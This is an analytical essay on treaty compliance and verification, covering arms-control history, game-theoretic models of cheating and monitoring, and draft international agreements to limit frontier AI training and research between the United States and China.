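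Governments can agree on soft law quickly, give up less freedom under it, and revise it when they learn more. This matters for AI because nobody knows which limits will make sense in three years. Treaties can be flexible too. Chayes and Chayes describe several that put technical matters in an annex, which the members can change by vote without ratifying the whole text again. A limit on computing power would suit such an annex.

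### Do states comply because they promised?

Chayes and Chayes believe that states tend to keep their treaties, for three reasons. The first is economy of effort. Officials don't have time to keep reconsidering whether to comply, so they follow the rule, and a colleague who wants to break it has to persuade the others. The second is that treaties tend to fit states' interests, because years of negotiation among many agencies and governments shape what each state thinks it wants, and a state need not sign a text that doesn't suit it. The third is a sense of legal obligation. Chayes and Chayes think that if the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system with no treaty in force, the United States would have responded with a limited military or political move, whereas the same system built in violation of the ABM Treaty would have provoked hostility "across the board".

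Some scholars argue that most treaty breaches come from vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and that governments should respond with consultation, technical help and more openness. They consider punishment costly, hard to organise and seldom effective.

A real case only partly fits Chayes and Chayes's ABM Treaty example. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The United States protested for years but stayed in the treaty, and in 1987 it signed a new one with the Soviet Union on medium-range missiles. This reaction was much milder than Chayes and Chayes would predict. But the United States could use the treaty to turn its suspicion into a definite charge, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

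Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can measure how often states comply with treaties in general. They call the tendency to comply a background assumption that is useful for people who design treaties. They also point out that a treaty can fail even when states comply with it. Members of the international whaling convention kept fully to its quotas, but the whale population still collapsed because the quotas were too high.

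Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties but doubt that this is strong evidence that treaties change what states do. They imagine a school board member who counts the wrong notes at orchestra concerts, finds no more in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75%, and decides that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to write, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect somebody to break.

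Downs and colleagues measure the difficulty of a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties bring larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat rises faster. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and value each period at 95% of the one before. Two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, but even permanent retaliation can't protect a cut of more than about 37%.

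Cold War arms control looks shallow by this standard. The first strategic arms agreement, signed in 1972, froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none. It let the Soviet Union finish those already under construction. The second, signed in 1979, let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%. Later treaties cut much deeper, and the 1991 START agreement reduced the warheads it covered by about 40%. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count these treaties as evidence against their argument, because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was collapsing and nobody knows what the Soviet Union would have done without a treaty. This is a fair point, but it also makes their claim hard to refute.

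The history of trade agreements supports the view that treaties demanding more of their members need stronger enforcement. As tariffs fell, governments strengthened enforcement. Under the agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and the members authorised retaliation only once. The WTO made authorisation nearly automatic. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, shows what can happen when a demanding treaty has no enforcement. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations and did little about those it noticed.

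Chayes and Chayes have the better account of incident reporting and common definitions of terms, which require little sacrifice. A missed report is more likely to come from confusion than deceit, and punishing it would encourage people to hide faults. Downs and colleagues are more convincing on limits to how powerful a model a country may train, which would require states to give up much more.

### Signing as a signal

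A related dispute concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's agreement. Governments that accept it promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade and services. The political scientist Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted the clause restricted payments less often than others. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that these governments may have signed because they already expected to keep their payments open. The treaty would then screen for governments already willing to comply, without constraining them. After correcting for this, von Stein found that the legal commitment itself had little effect.

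Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them, so evidence of screening doesn't rule out constraint. They also argued that von Stein's statistical method relied on strong assumptions and that selection explained little of the difference between the two sets of results. They put most weight on the first few years after a government lifts its last restriction, which they considered decisive for whether it stays open.

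The exchange did not settle how strongly treaties constrain states, and rules on payments differ greatly from limits on weapons. But even a treaty that only screens out states unlikely to comply could help the United States and China if they are in a stag hunt, where each would hold back if it were confident enough that the other would. A government that planned to race would not want inspectors or a public debate in its legislature, so a rival's willingness to accept them is some evidence that it plans to hold back. Signing a treaty without such requirements reveals very little, since a state that planned to cheat would sign as readily as any other. Such reassurance would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would do better by racing even if the other held back.

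### Two hundred studies of treaties

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, tried to answer this question by pooling existing research. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. Of these, 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically in a meta-analysis. The meta-analysis covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers.

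Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. A few treaties were associated with harm. For example, child labour rose among countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

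Trade may be an exception because members of a trade treaty can punish a violation in kind. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that if one WTO member raises a barrier, another can raise one against it. A government cannot usefully punish another for mistreating its citizens by mistreating its own. This difference would explain why, in the results, trade and finance treaties worked with or without an enforcement mechanism, such as a sanction that a court or committee can impose, while other treaties seemed to do better only if they had one.

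Mechanisms for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This seems to count against Chayes and Chayes, who rely heavily on openness. The timing of the effects fits their view better. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, studies that measured a treaty's effects from its signature found the largest ones, those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured from entry into force found none. Hoffman infers that treaties work mostly through socialisation, as officials absorb new expectations while they negotiate. That may be so, but von Stein's objection applies here as well. States that had already decided to change would produce the same pattern, because they would sign at about the time they changed anyway.

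These results are weakest for security treaties. The review included only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes the ABM Treaty, New START and almost every other nuclear limit that Washington and Moscow agreed between themselves. The researchers' plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed environment, finance, health, human rights, humanitarianism and trade as example fields to compare, but not security. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that some treaties may have shown no effect because nobody had studied them rigorously enough. The review therefore gives good reason to doubt a global AI declaration without penalties, but it hardly applies to a treaty between two powers. If anything, it is mildly encouraging about such a treaty, since treaties negotiated among fewer than about five countries did better than those with hundreds of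 signatories.

Eslava, Esteves and Rohner (2025) assembled data for 1850 to 2014 and found that worldwide surges in treaty-making made war less likely between unequal pairs of states, which protected small countries from larger ones. China and the United States are not an unequal pair in this sense, so the finding is more relevant to the countries around them.

### Why some treaties hold

The economist Scott Barrett asked which treaties could last without a world government to enforce them. He calls a treaty self-enforcing if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. Suppose that a country loses 1 point by restraining itself, but its restraint gives every country, itself included, 0.6. No country restrains itself alone, because it would lose 0.4. If two countries restrain themselves, each gets 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. If either left, the other would stop too and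 both would get nothing, so both stay.

Now suppose there are ten such countries and two have joined. A third would get 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 by joining, but by staying out it gets 1.2 from the efforts of the first two. It therefore stays out, and so do the rest, although each would get 5 if all ten joined. Members can change this by penalising outsiders. Joining always leaves a country 0.4 worse off than staying out, so any penalty larger than 0.4 would bring in all ten.

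The example helps to explain why five well-known treaties fared so differently.

| Treaty | What it required | What a member risked by cheating or leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No biological weapons | Little, since nobody inspected | The Soviet Union secretly kept a huge programme |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Almost no missile defences | New defences or more missiles on the other side | The United States left in 2002 |
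| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Cuts in chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Loss of trade in those chemicals | Nearly every country joined and use collapsed |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The return of the other side's missiles | The United States accused Russia of cheating and left in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | At most 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | An unlimited and less visible rival arsenal | Russia suspended it in 2023; it expired in February 2026 |

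The Montreal Protocol barred members from trading the controlled chemicals with outsiders, a kind of penalty that makes joining worthwhile. Downs and colleagues think the treaty achieved less than its reputation suggests. They quote Barrett's judgement that it may not have improved much on what countries would have done anyway, and note that most of the cuts came before ratification. Their criticism fits the original text, which required only a 50% cut in the main chemicals. From 1990 onward, governments strengthened the treaty until it required a complete phase-out, supported by both the trade ban and a new fund to help poorer countries comply.

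The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on bad meat, but Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. No member has ever used the convention's exit clause, but the Soviet case suggests that this is poor evidence of success, because a government that can cheat unseen has no reason to leave. The other members could not sensibly have retaliated in kind. If Britain had resumed making anthrax to punish Moscow, it would have endangered everyone else and weakened the ban.

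In a treaty between two rivals, each side can punish the other, and only the other, by leaving. This threat kept the ABM Treaty in force for thirty years, because each superpower knew that new defences would prompt the other to build more missiles. But by 2001 Russia was too poor for a new arms race, and the Bush administration was more worried about attacks by terrorists and smaller states. The United States withdrew lawfully after giving six months' notice. Russia responded by abandoning another arms treaty that had never taken effect.

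The INF Treaty between Washington and Moscow stopped being self-enforcing partly because of a third country. From 2014, American officials accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned. Donald Trump also complained that China, which had never joined, could build as many such missiles as it liked. A third party could also undermine an AI agreement between Washington and Beijing.

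New START was more successful than its end suggests. The United States and Russia both met its limits on time in 2018, four years after Russia annexed Crimea. In 2021 they extended it for five years, the only extension its text allowed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and accused the United States of violating the treaty, but said it would stay within the numerical limits.

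### Can rivals with opposed aims limit arms at all?

Colin Gray, a strategist who advised the Reagan administration, argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control is possible only between states that don't need it. Rival states arm because their political aims conflict. While the conflict lasts, neither side will give up a weapon it expects to need, so they will agree only on limits that don't matter. Once the conflict fades, they would disarm anyway. Gray's argument fits the Cold War fairly well. Détente eased tensions in the 1970s, but the political conflict continued, and the agreements of that period set only shallow limits. The deep cuts came after Gorbachev had begun to end the conflict.

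It fits New START less well, since Russia and the United States carried out the treaty's cuts while their relations were getting worse. A shallow limit can also be useful. Chayes and Chayes recall that Pentagon officials repeatedly told Congress during the Cold War that treaties helped them plan by making Soviet forces more predictable. A general who knows roughly how many missiles the other side will have in five years needs fewer of his own as insurance.

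Gray's argument also assumes that the weapon is useful to whoever holds it. That would not be true of superintelligence if both governments feared losing control of it, as they do in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. If they expected to control it, Gray would probably be right, and a treaty could cover accident reports and definitions but would be unlikely to limit the size of the largest models.

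### What the draft AI treaties would require

The Council of Europe has adopted a binding convention on AI, mainly among democracies, but no treaty limits how far the United States and China may develop it. Researchers have drafted several that would. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) is the most demanding. Under its first article, each party would promise not to develop, deploy or seek to develop superintelligence "by any means". Parties would also have to assist, or at least not impede, one another's reasonable measures to dissuade and prevent such development in countries outside the agreement. Some weaker AI systems would be acceptable only under international supervision, and only parties could work on them, or own or make chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision.

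The draft goes further than its closest model, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of a weapon that already exists and bars nuclear powers from helping others get it. Scher and colleagues consider that too weak for a technology that nobody can be allowed to build even once, on purpose or by accident.

The clause on chips resembles the trade ban in the Montreal Protocol, because a country that stayed outside would lose the hardware it needs. This would give states that import their chips a strong incentive to join. The incentive would be weaker for China, which already makes some of its own, so it would need another reason to agree. The clause on outsiders is more troubling because "reasonable measures" could mean anything from a diplomatic protest to the bombing of a data centre, and two governments that had signed the treaty might discover in a crisis that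 they interpret the phrase differently. Chayes and Chayes consider vague wording one of the most common causes of breaches, and here the vague wording would concern the use of force.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) sets out a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The moratorium takes principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its main rule caps the computing power that anyone may use to build a model.

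*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield et al., 2025) recommends a conditional treaty instead. Development above a threshold of computing power could continue only with audits of the model, its security and the developer's management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risk were unacceptable. Until the first such order, the treaty would demand less of governments than a ban. A developer that had spent billions on a model would then press its government to ignore the auditors, so the treaty would demand much more of that government when compliance mattered most. It would also be awkward to build on the existing network of institutes, because China doesn't belong to it.

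### How an AI treaty should end

Governments that expect large benefits from AI would be hard to persuade to accept a ban that could never be lifted. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks when the parties should relax a limit on training and how one of them could leave. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed, that a few less capable states have not, and that no party can switch off another's computers. The main penalty for cheating would then be a damaged reputation, which is very little enforcement for so deep a treaty by the standard of Downs and colleagues.

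Finke surveyed earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None lists achievements that would end the agreement. They mostly deal with members that want to leave early. Several arms treaties let a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Notice periods range from three months under New START to two years under the Washington Naval Treaty. Omitting the exit clause might not prevent members from leaving, because the general law of treaties still allows withdrawal if every party consents and, in rare cases, after a fundamental change that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks a non-member's sudden progress in AI might count as such a change.

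Finke uses four criteria to compare ways of relaxing the limit. The most important is accuracy, which means that the condition for relaxing the limit reflects whether AI has really become safe enough. Next is how much freedom the condition leaves each state, followed by verifiability, which means that everyone can tell when the parties have met the condition. The last is precedent, or whether earlier treaties have used such a condition successfully.

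| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

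Progress in safety does best on the most important criterion, but it is hard to write into a treaty. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Under a treaty that counted the first result as proof of safety, states would have lifted the limit too soon.

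Finke therefore recommends imposing the limit at once, for five years, and deciding later on the conditions for relaxing it. During the five years a new organisation would propose those conditions, which would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. Finke's model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments agreed to study damage to the ozone layer before they agreed on binding cuts. Unlike the convention, the proposal would impose a limit during the research, because Finke thinks AI moves too fast to wait for the results.

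Under Finke's proposal, a party could leave the treaty early after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which an outsider obtains enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest such build so far took about four months, so parties that gave notice when building began would be free to respond by the time it finished. The period is fairly short, though about 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier survey had a shorter one. Finke would drop the exit clause if no outsider could catch up, partly because of how states have used such clauses. North Korea, for example, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and many members still don't accept that it has left.

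A four-month notice period protects the parties better against outsiders than against each other. If China or the United States wanted to leave the treaty in order to race, it could order chips and plan data centres before giving notice, and its rival would have only four months to catch up. A longer period would reduce that danger but bind both of them for longer while an outsider advanced. No notice period solves both problems, so the choice depends on which danger the parties fear more and how early they could detect preparations.

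The five-year term has a similar weakness. Finke notes that developers who expected the limit to end would use the last part of it to prepare for a sprint. Governments would also have less to lose by cheating, since retaliation means little when the agreement is about to expire. A promised renewal would help, but under Finke's plan either side could block it, and the side that expected to win the race would have the most reason to do so.

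## Can compliance be checked without exposing secrets, and for how long?

Notice periods and exit clauses protect a government only if it learns of a breach in time to respond. Two rivals can therefore safely agree only to rules that each can check the other is following. But checking is also risky, because an inspector who can see whether a laboratory is breaking the rules can usually see much else.

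### Why states refuse inspectors

States spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, largely free of agreed limits, although rivals that limited their weapons together could keep the same balance of power for less money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that such agreements are rare because monitoring can endanger the inspected state. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it. The usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete in their view because a state could prove its compliance by letting the other side look wherever it liked. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating but not so much that it endangers the inspected state, a problem they call the transparency-security trade-off.

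In their model, state A fears that state B will arm. In each period, A either acts against B, for example by attacking it or building up its own forces, or offers B a share of what they are disputing. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. B can then spend an amount k on new weapons, which it obtains with probability λ (lambda). If the attempt fails, A still has a chance τ (tau) of detecting it. τ depends on A's spies and satellites, and inspections and reports raise it if B is open.

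An agreement without inspections is possible if, and only if:

d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλW − k

As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, d is the discount factor. S is what the two states together save by avoiding arming and conflict, and W is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than under punishment. The left side is the most that A can offer B for complying, multiplied by the chance that cheating is detected. The right side is B's expected gain from trying to arm, minus the cost. B complies if the reward it expects to lose by cheating is at least as large as the gain it expects.

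Suppose d is 0.9, k is 0.1, S is 2 and W is 6.5. If an attempt to arm succeeds 10% of the time, A needs about a 19% chance of detecting a failed attempt in each period. If it succeeds 20% of the time, A needs about a 49% chance. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore require much better monitoring.

If spies and satellites are not enough, B has to admit inspectors. Inspections must raise τ enough to deter B from cheating, but they must also give A so little military advantage that it would rather keep the agreement than use what it has learned to attack or outbuild B. Where weapons and other secrets are close together, there may be no level of inspection that meets both conditions. If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because B could safely offer as much access as A needed.

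Without an agreement, A already expects B to arm, so B gains nothing by hiding it. Coe and Vaynman prove in an appendix that B stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore poor evidence that a state is cheating.

### Iraq, the interwar navies and the Cold War

American officials made that mistake with Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States could not rely on spying alone, since Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear and biological work. Thorough inspections would have had to cover Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes but also protected Saddam. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing visits, almost always at sites tied to the regime's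 security. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing the danger that inspections would expose him to his enemies. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. The recordings are good evidence of why Iraq resisted, but the United States wanted Saddam gone and might have found other reasons to fight.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Civilian factories could quickly switch to military aircraft, and conscripts could fill an army just as fast, so limits on either would have needed inspectors. Intrusive inspections had worked in defeated Germany, but Britain refused them at home. The Admiralty feared they would reveal how low its stocks had fallen, which would have made France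 doubt Britain's promise to defend it. The Admiralty was confident it could spot any large excess in warships, though spying had its limits even at sea, as with Japan's oversized cruiser.

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missiles in 1972, after satellites had made launchers easier to count. Intermediate-range missiles were harder to count because they moved on trucks. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. Negotiators settled for narrower access, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both sides then judged the risk small enough to sign the INF Treaty in 1987.

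Officials in all three periods said they worried about the trade-off, so it was clearly real. It is less certain how often it was decisive. Coe and Vaynman note that these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but we can't tell from their cases how much of that arming easier inspection would have prevented.

They expect the trade-off to be milder between open societies, where a rival can learn a lot from the press and few of the relevant sites belong to the military. This is discouraging for an agreement between the United States and China. A neutral inspector could help by reporting only whether each side was complying, but each side would have to believe that the other had not placed spies on the inspector's staff.

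### Telling a weapon from a product

Monitoring is harder still when military and civilian versions of a technology are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, sorted 24 weapon technologies by two qualities. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how closely inspectors must look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how many other secrets inspectors would see. The data contain 29 cases because some technologies changed over time.

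| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships, combat aircraft, armoured vehicles: agreements with no inspections or tightly restricted ones |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern satellites: no agreements |

The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. States accept this because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of their armed forces. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could tell what Soviet ones were for. By the 1980s satellites served whole armies and industries, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.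 Among technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, the only agreement was the ban on biological weapons, which has no inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe also offer a different explanation for the 1972 missile agreement. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. A decade later, the missiles stood in silos and the space rockets had become larger, so American analysts could tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this mainly to these differences, not to better satellites. But satellites improved over the same years, so the case can't settle which mattered more.

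AI is not among the 29 cases, but in their conclusion Vaynman and Volpe predict that it will belong with cyber weapons and drones. The difference between military and civilian AI systems may lie deep in their code, and AI is spreading through both armies and economies. Vaynman and Volpe expect the obstacles to controlling military AI to be insurmountable and suggest rules on behaviour instead, since other states can observe what a system does. Under such rules, however, a government can respond only after the damage is done.

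This prediction is persuasive for limits on military uses of AI, such as the Shenzhen understanding. It applies less well to a limit on all very large training runs, because inspectors would not have to decide which ones were military. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar years, when the powers could have banned all motor vehicles. Such a ban would have been easier to monitor than one on military vehicles, but would have hurt their economies too much. A general limit on training would also sacrifice civilian benefits, but inspectors could start with chips and buildings, which are much easier to find than a purpose hidden in software. They would still work close to many commercial secrets and perhaps some military ones.

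### Checking large AI projects

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out how governments could check projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. AI companies and cloud providers would first declare which large groups of chips they own and what they use them for. A verifier would then need to check that the declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared chips did no other large-scale work, and that nobody had a large undeclared group of chips. A cheat would exploit the weakest of these checks, so the system would be only about as strong as that one.

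Declarations of computing power can leave out some of what a country has. They also reveal where data centres are, which could help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues consider this risk tolerable because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Declarations of how the computing power is used are far more sensitive, since they would include model weights, training data and code.

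Counting chips would help inspectors find undeclared data centres. A registry could record each chip's owner and location, and inspectors could check random samples from manufacture to destruction. If many chips were missing, someone might be building a data centre in secret. The count would reveal how many chips each buyer had bought. It would also have to include chips made in China, so American or neutral inspectors would need access to Chinese factories.

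Inspectors inside a data centre could confirm that the chips were there and that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment, but they could not tell what a chip was computing by looking at it. They might also learn about the site's security. In nuclear inspections, the host's representatives accompany inspectors at all times, and hosts could do the same at data centres.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification to find out what the chips are doing. Each layer could in principle cover all four tasks on its own, so one could make up for another's failure.

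| Layer | What it could show | What it could miss | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which code and data a chip used | Work on chips with broken security | Models and code, if the protection fails |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Cheating that imitates permitted traffic | Sensitive data, if a device contains a hidden function |
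| Power meters and other physical sensors | Whether chips did much more work than declared | Small projects within the margin of error | Details of how a data centre operates |
| Whistleblowers | Any breach that an employee knows about | Projects with few and loyal staff | Whatever else the employee passes on |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | People who lie well | Unrelated knowledge held by staff |
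| National intelligence | Hidden sites and plans, without the rival's consent | Well-hidden projects | Anything else the spies can reach |

A check on a declared training run might combine several of these. Power meters would record how hard the chips worked. The verifier would rerun random segments of the training on its own chips to check for roughly the same results, then compare the declared work with the power used. To protect the model, as the sensor at the missile factory protected missile designs, the verifier would supply and guard the chips for the test, while the developer's side would control the room around them and let out only a little information, such as "pass" or "fail". The test is not yet reliable, because a developer might be able to fake records of training that never happened.

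The chip layer would give the clearest view but may be the hardest to trust. Intel reported that researchers had found 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's related security technologies in 2024. A Chinese verifier would also have to trust chips designed by an American company, or the reverse. Replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can add them to existing chips and both governments can examine them first. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing with Anthropic on a small scale, but testing a hostile state would be much harder than testing a cooperative company.

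Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people are closer to ready, but their value depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are. A government running a secret project could also punish its whistleblowers. So for now, the six layers are mostly a research plan. National intelligence is the only layer that needs no agreement from the other side.

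### Why research is harder to check than training

Limits on training would not stop developers from finding ways to do more with the same chips, so some draft treaties would restrict research too. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, finds that research restrictions would be harder for governments to check than training limits. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe are meant for thousands of chips, and Scher knows of no way to find every group of eight in the world.

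Research also resembles ordinary programming, and a team can do it in any office. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, a small activity that looks like permitted work requires more intrusive inspections. Inspectors would have to read researchers' code, plans and perhaps messages. This would expose much more than counting chips would, and it could help a government persecute its critics.

Two facts make the task less hopeless. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret laboratory would eventually need more chips to find out which ones work at scale. Few people can advance the most capable models, probably tens of thousands, and most of them would probably stop if the research were illegal. Scher guesses that total effort would then fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative.

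The second advantage may not last, because AI companies are automating their own research. A secret project now needs experts and chips. Once AI systems can do the experts' work, it will need only chips and a copy of a capable model, and there will be fewer people who could be interviewed or report it. For this reason, Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

Of the 28 measures in Scher's catalogue, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering look best for finding secret projects, and automated code review looks best for known companies. Checking large training runs for methods that nobody had published before the agreement also looks promising. A secret laboratory could still discover such a method, but it could not use it in the large monitored data centres where it would be most valuable. Scher also suggests short-notice inspections like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention,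 which lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. No member has ever used that right, so the convention is weak evidence that such inspections would work between rivals.

### Why a pause becomes harder to guard

Even good monitoring may not stay adequate for long. Baker and colleagues warn that breaches will become easier as factories make more and better chips and developers learn to use them more efficiently. Gan models how this would affect a three-year pause between a leader and a follower. The numbers come from a scenario or are Gan's own choices, not estimates of American or Chinese abilities.

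The follower starts six months behind. If it breaks the agreement while the leader stays paused, it catches up after 12 months rather than six. About 81% of its early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, but it gains less from these as the gap closes and has to rely on its own, slower research. The leader therefore has 12 months to discover the breach and restart.

Both countries keep building data centres during the pause. In the example, computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the pace of research every year. A follower that cheats two years into the pause is no closer to the leader than it was on the first day, but it has much more computing power, so it catches up in less than half the time it would have taken at the start.

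| Months since the pause began | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring (racing = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

A shorter response window requires more monitoring, and at some point the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. To find that point, let R = 2.5 be each country's payoff when both pause, P = 1 its payoff when both race, and T = 3.2 its payoff from a secret advance that the other does not answer. Monitoring that would find a breach m times a month on average misses it for a whole window of w months with probability e^(−mw). Complying is at least as good as cheating when:

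R ≥ T × e^(−mw) + P × (1 − e^(−mw))

This rearranges to m ≥ ln[(T − P)/(R − P)]/w, or 0.383/w with these payoffs. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and cooperation is worth only R − P = 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that limit, the window must be at least 0.383/(1.5/27), or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below it 18.9 months into the pause, after which the countries would rather race than accept enough monitoring to sustain cooperation.

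Both countries could make the agreement last longer by promising to do the same safety research and letting each other verify it. In Gan's simulation, this lowers the risk of catastrophe during a three-year pause by about a third. Cooperation becomes more valuable, so cheating is less tempting and monitoring is worth more. The critical window falls to 5.44 months, and cooperation lasts 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring instead reduces the critical window to 3.45 months and extends cooperation to 31.8 months. By then so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating rival could catch up, and the model no longer applies. Doubling the cost makes agreement impossible even at the start. If the leader needs two months to restart after finding a breach, it can rely on the agreement for only 10.9 months.

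These figures describe when cheating stops being worthwhile, but it could still succeed. At the minimum level of monitoring, about 68% of breaches would not be detected in time. To reduce this to 10% at the start of the pause, a government would need about 3.5 times as much monitoring as either country would pay for in the example. Leaders who consider a successful breach catastrophic might therefore reject an agreement that Gan's calculation allows.

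### Why a more equal rival makes it harder

A follower with as much computing power as the leader would depend less on borrowed ideas. Its own research would not slow as the gap closed and would speed up as computing power grew. If it started six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than the countries would pay for. They could start an agreement only if monitoring were much cheaper, for example half the cost.

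If the two countries were also equal in capability, any secret progress would immediately put the country that cheated ahead. An agreement could then work only if a small lead were not decisive. In Gan's example, cooperation lasts 12.4 months if a country needs a 12-month lead to gain a decisive advantage, and it never starts if a six-month lead is enough. As China catches up, an agreement that would work today may become impossible. But American restrictions that keep China behind may also make China less willing to sign one.

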